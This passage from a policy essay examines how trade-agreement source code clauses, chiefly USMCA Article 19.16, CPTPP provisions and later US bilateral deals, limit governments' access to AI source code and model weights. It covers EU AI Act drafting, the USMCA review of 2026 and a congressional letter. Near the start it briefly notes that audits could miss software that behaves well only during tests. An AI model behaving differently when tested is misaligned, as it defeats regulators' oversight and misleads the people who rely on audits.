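If Canada required no inspection before sale, but a regulator demanded the code to investigate a rejected applicant's complaint, that demand might not be a condition of sale. Even if it were, paragraph 2 would allow it, provided the regulator protected the code from unauthorized disclosure.

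Canada could combine the two approaches by having private auditors test every product's outputs and letting the regulator demand code when the results raised doubts. Such a law would probably comply with Article 19.16 and would catch many of the problems that concern the critics. It could still miss software that behaves well only during tests. Under the present text, Canada could also require access to weights. If the three governments adopted CCIA's proposal, Canada could no longer make that access a condition of sale.

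### Evidence from practice

The best evidence that a source code clause has affected an AI law comes from the EU. In *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* (2023), Luca Bertuzzi of the news site Euractiv described internal European Commission documents that Irion had obtained through a freedom of information request. *Digital Trade Rulez*, from the trade policy newsletter Most Favoured Nation, reproduces the main passages.

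In a note of 9 April 2021, the Commission's trade department asked for changes to the draft AI Act so that it would match the EU's trade agreement with Britain. The draft gave independent auditors and public authorities "full" access to source code. The department wanted to delete "full", limit the auditors' access to what they needed to assess a high-risk system, and require confidentiality from everyone who saw the code. The Commission made all these changes before publishing its proposal later that month.

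The documents show that a trade commitment influenced the drafting of an AI law, which is more than the critics could show for the USMCA. But the Commission narrowed access without abolishing it, and some of the changes, such as the duty of confidentiality, were sensible anyway. Officials made a cautious judgment about what the agreement allowed, and no panel had told them to make the changes, so Jones and colleagues go too far in saying the EU "had to" reduce its ambitions.

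When a non-governmental organisation asked for the trade department's correspondence on the AI Act, the Commission withheld all or part of four later documents on the subject because releasing them might weaken its position in trade talks, including at the WTO. It released most of this material in September 2024, after the Act had passed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give full public access*.

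New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, found that the digital rules in the CPTPP posed significant risks to Māori interests and that the agreement's exceptions did not adequately reduce them. Jones and colleagues report that the government then stopped negotiating source code provisions in new agreements, including the one with Britain.

No trade panel appears to have ruled on a source code clause, so there is no authoritative answer on what "specific" means or whether such clauses protect weights. The ACLU letter notes that no one has brought a credible trade challenge to the EU's data protection law or California's privacy law, but neither law makes disclosing source code a general condition of sale. The lack of disputes also doesn't show how often governments weaken bills to avoid a dispute, as the Commission did in April 2021.

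## How US policy changed in 2023 and afterwards

On 24 October 2023 the United States stopped supporting the source code clause in the WTO e-commerce talks. USTR said that many countries, including the United States, were examining their approaches to data and source code and the effect of trade rules on both. To leave "enough policy space" for those debates, it had dropped its support for proposals that might "prejudice or hinder" them. USTR did not list the proposals, which covered source code, cross-border data flows and data localization. The United States had put them forward in 2019 and modelled them on the USMCA.

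USTR treated the critics' claim that a source code clause prevents AI audits as an open question, and declined to settle it by treaty while Congress was still debating. The decision did not change any existing agreement. Article 19.16 of the USMCA and Article 17 of the US–Japan agreement continued to bind the United States, which could have ended those obligations only by renegotiating or withdrawing.

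The United States' gain in room to legislate is less clear than USTR's wording implies. A WTO version of the source code rule would still have let Congress demand code from American companies. But it would have given companies in about 90 WTO members, including China, the protection that companies in Canada, Mexico and Japan already had. If Congress had then required every AI developer to submit its code before sale, any of those governments might have objected. Congress could have exempted foreign developers, but that would have put American ones at a disadvantage.

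The Biden administration also chose not to pursue the disputed digital provisions in the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, according to Public Citizen's *Making NAFTA Worse*. Those talks had prompted the civil rights groups' letter five months earlier.

### Reactions in Washington

BSA and the Global Data Alliance responded with a joint statement on 25 October. BSA (2023) called the decision a blow to US workers and predicted that it would encourage "digitally authoritarian and protectionist measures". It also accused USTR of reversing positions dating from the Obama administration and of abandoning a plan for high-standard digital rules the Biden administration had announced about a year earlier. The charge of reversal is fair, because the Obama administration negotiated the TPP, which has a source code article, though a narrower one than the USMCA's.

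But BSA was wrong to say that USTR was walking away from the WTO negotiations. USTR had withdrawn support only for particular proposals and had said that it would remain "an active participant". BSA gave source code one sentence, which described the abandoned rules as protection against forced access and malicious cyberactivity. Most of the rest was about the movement of data, which Whitlock also emphasized when he testified on the USMCA two years later.

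Members of Congress disagreed about the decision. BSA wrote in its November 2025 comments on the USMCA that nearly 100 senators and representatives from both parties had criticised the decision, a figure it took from a compilation by the Global Data Alliance, which it administers. Public Citizen reports that many other members welcomed the decision, along with civil society groups and smaller technology companies, but gives no number. Both accounts can be true, and neither shows what most of Congress thought.

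The support from smaller technology companies complicates BSA's claim to speak for US industry. A company that depends on a larger rival's search engine or app store may gain if regulators can examine how the rival ranks its competitors. Public Citizen similarly argues that competition authorities may need source code to check whether large platforms favour their own products.

BSA later argued that the withdrawal had created "a strategic void for adversaries to fill". There is little sign of such a void on source code, since India and Britain adopted their own version of the clause in 2025 without the United States. Their agreement also suggests that critics could not stop the clause from spreading by changing US policy alone.

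### The WTO text

Like the United States, the EU had proposed a rule on source code. But the text that Australia, Japan and Singapore published in July 2024, as chairs of the talks, has no article on source code and no rules on cross-border data flows or data localization. It covers less contentious subjects, including electronic signatures, paperless trading and online consumer protection. The United States still did not endorse it, partly because it wanted a stronger security exception.

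The clause probably disappeared mainly because the US withdrew its support. The chairs of the WTO talks needed broad agreement, and the largest exporter of software was no longer asking for the clause. China was unlikely to push for it, since Chinese practices were the main reason the rule had been proposed. This was a serious setback for BSA's strategy of building precedents among friendly countries, because the talks were the most obvious way to extend those precedents to China.

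When WTO ministers met again in March 2026, the main digital dispute was over customs duties. Since 1998, WTO members had observed a moratorium on duties on electronic transmissions such as downloads. It lapsed at the end of the month after Brazil and Turkey blocked its renewal, as Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran recounts in Policy Options (2026). He sees the lapse as an opening for Canada and other countries to reconsider the basic rules of digital trade. The lapse did not directly affect source code, which the moratorium never covered. In the trade agenda it launched in April, BSA asked governments to commit to keeping electronic transmissions duty-free, alongside its usual request on source code.

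### Bilateral agreements under the second Trump administration

The first Trump administration had negotiated both the USMCA and the US–Japan agreement, and the second soon returned to the approach of those agreements. Jamieson Greer promised an "aggressive digital trade agenda" at his confirmation hearings, according to Public Citizen. He has pursued it largely through bilateral deals called Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, which combine tariff terms with commitments on other trade barriers. The Cambodian agreement, for example, which the World Trade Institute's *Cambodia* page reproduces, sets the duties each country will charge on the other's goods, and the United States applies a "revised reciprocal tariff rate".

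The United States signed the first two agreements, with Malaysia and Cambodia, on 26 October 2025, almost two years after the WTO withdrawal. An agreement with El Salvador followed on 29 January 2026, according to USTR's *Presidential Tariff Actions*. The United States also reached agreements with Indonesia and Ecuador in 2026.

BSA welcomed the source code protections in the Malaysian agreement. The agreement also bars Malaysia from compelling US companies to transfer "proprietary knowledge", according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Cambodia made a similar commitment not to "impose any condition or enforce any undertaking" involving technology transfer, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States-Cambodia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

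"Proprietary knowledge" is a much broader term than "source code" or "algorithm expressed in that source code". It resembles the "other trade secrets" that BSA wants the USMCA to cover, and it could plausibly include the weights of a commercial AI model. This would give a US company a better textual argument for refusing to hand its weights to a Malaysian regulator than it has under Article 19.16.

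These commitments also differ from the USMCA in whom they bind. According to Digital Policy Alert, Malaysia and Cambodia accept the restriction and US companies receive the protection. The commitments do not limit what Congress can demand from AI developers, so they avoid the concern that USTR raised in 2023. The partner governments may have fewer experts and less influence over a foreign AI company than the United States has, so the critics' argument about policy space applies to Malaysia at least as strongly as it did to the United States.

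### The USMCA review of 2026

The USMCA lasts 16 years, but Article 34.7 required the three governments to meet on its sixth anniversary and say whether they wanted to extend it for another 16. When they met by video on 1 July 2026, Mexico and Canada supported an extension, but the United States refused. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026), Greer objected to extending the agreement "in its current form".

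The USMCA remains fully in force, including its source code clause, although USTR added that "the USMCA is not renewed". White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026), a law firm's guide to the decision, explains that the original term runs until 1 July 2036. Until then, the governments must hold a joint review every year. They can still agree to the 16-year extension at any time, without first renegotiating the text, if the three heads of government confirm it in writing. Any of the three may also leave the agreement on six months' notice.

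We can infer little about US policy on source code from the refusal. USTR referred to the agreement's "shortcomings" and to US trade deficits with Mexico and Canada, and did not mention digital trade. Its talks with Mexico have concentrated on goods. The first round, in May, dealt with rules of origin for cars, steel and aluminium, and economic security. The second, in June, added agriculture, labour and the environment. For the third, USTR's *Joint Statement from Ambassador Jamieson Greer and Mexican Secretary of Economy* (2026) listed electronic payment services among the subjects, but not source code or AI.

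Canada had not begun detailed negotiations with the United States by July, and its stated priority was relief from US tariffs on steel, aluminium, cars and lumber. It also has less reason to press for changes to Article 19.16 because it has no general AI law for the clause to obstruct. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Rahimian Bajgiran considers this a reason to act now, because Canada could otherwise accept limits on AI regulation before deciding what regulation it wants. When he wrote in May, the government had not published a position on the digital chapter.

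The industry groups wanted the agreement renewed. CCIA (2026) said so on the day of the meeting and stressed that the agreement had not ended. In comments the previous November, it had warned USTR that a major renegotiation would involve a long process of trade-offs that could weaken the digital rules. BSA had also urged USTR to reject any proposal to "reopen or dilute" the chapter. Annual reviews are unwelcome to groups that value the clause for its predictability, because they give opponents a new chance to attack it each year and leave its future after 2036 uncertain.

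Rethink Trade had opposed an extension the day before the meeting, in the American Economic Liberties Project's *As July 1 USMCA Review Looms, Rethink Trade Calls for Major Improvements* (2026). The critics got the delay they wanted from an administration that elsewhere promotes the kind of rule they oppose.

The next review of the USMCA is under way. In early October 2026, USTR asked the public for comments on how the agreement is working, whether the parties are complying with it and how it affects the North American economy. Comments are due by 12 January 2027 (Neuffer, 2026, *USTR initiates next stage of USMCA review*). USTR will also hold a public hearing, for which it had not yet set a date.

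### The Warren–Schakowsky letter

Three weeks after the July meeting, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky asked Greer to remove the source code clause from any revised USMCA. In their letter of 22 July, published by Schakowsky's office (2026), they argued that the clause is far broader than companies need to protect their intellectual property from theft. They linked it to harms such as surveillance pricing, automated management of workers and chatbots that may lead young people to hurt themselves.

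Warren and Schakowsky also asked Greer to answer six sets of questions by 5 August. They asked whether officials had discussed the secrecy of algorithms and source code with technology executives or lobbyists, and who had taken part. They also asked whether the administration had agreed to seek secrecy provisions in exchange for donations, including to President Trump's inaugural fund or the new White House ballroom. The letter presents no evidence of such an exchange. Finally, they asked whether the administration would promise not to sign any trade agreement that overrides federal, state or local power to regulate AI.

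The letter's most striking claim, that lobbyists want to extend the USMCA to model weights, goes back to CCIA's proposal by way of the December 2025 article from Public Citizen. The demand became broader at each step:

| Source | What governments would have to give up |
|---|---|
| CCIA, November 2025 | "mandating disclosure of AI model weights as a condition for marketing an AI application" |
| Public Citizen, December 2025 | Requesting information on model weights as a condition for market access |
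| Schakowsky's office, July 2026 | Requesting information on how model weights operate |

Under CCIA's wording, a government could still ask a developer how it trained a model, what its tests found and how it protects the weights. It could also demand the weights in an investigation unrelated to permission to sell. The version in the letter would prohibit even questions about how the weights work, and CCIA did not ask for that.

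Public Citizen does not attribute the demand to BSA. BSA's comments on AI and the USMCA are about other matters, such as preferential US access to the materials and components that AI systems need.

CCIA's proposal to protect weights was part of a longer AI annex. The three governments would promise not to disfavour AI models in their policy recommendations for having either open or closed weights or source code. They would base mandatory rules on risk and avoid "arbitrary" thresholds of computing power that disadvantage particular suppliers. A country that required AI systems to pass a conformity assessment would have to accept the results of assessments carried out in the other two. Governments could therefore still require testing, but if Canada accepted American test results, it might have difficulty insisting on a more demanding audit of its own.

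It is unclear whether the US government supports any of this. Rahimian Bajgiran refers to "the AI annex that the U.S. is proposing", but his evidence is indirect. In its March 2026 annual report on foreign trade barriers, USTR criticised Canada's plans for a sovereign cloud (cloud computing under national control) in terms close to CCIA's filing. From this he infers that CCIA's requests are a good guide to what USTR will later seek. One match on cloud services is weak evidence for a prediction about model weights, and he acknowledges in the same article that CCIA's submissions "are not U.S. government policy".

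Warren and Schakowsky also warned that trade rules could stop US states from enforcing their own AI laws. Only the federal government could use the USMCA in court against those laws, but the present administration might be willing to try. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that, according to Public Citizen, threatens dozens of state AI laws with lawsuits by a Justice Department task force. But Article 19.16 would give the task force a limited argument, because in the United States it protects only software that Canadian or Mexican companies own. If California required every AI developer to disclose its source code before sale, the federal government could use the clause on behalf of a developer in Toronto, but not one in San Francisco.
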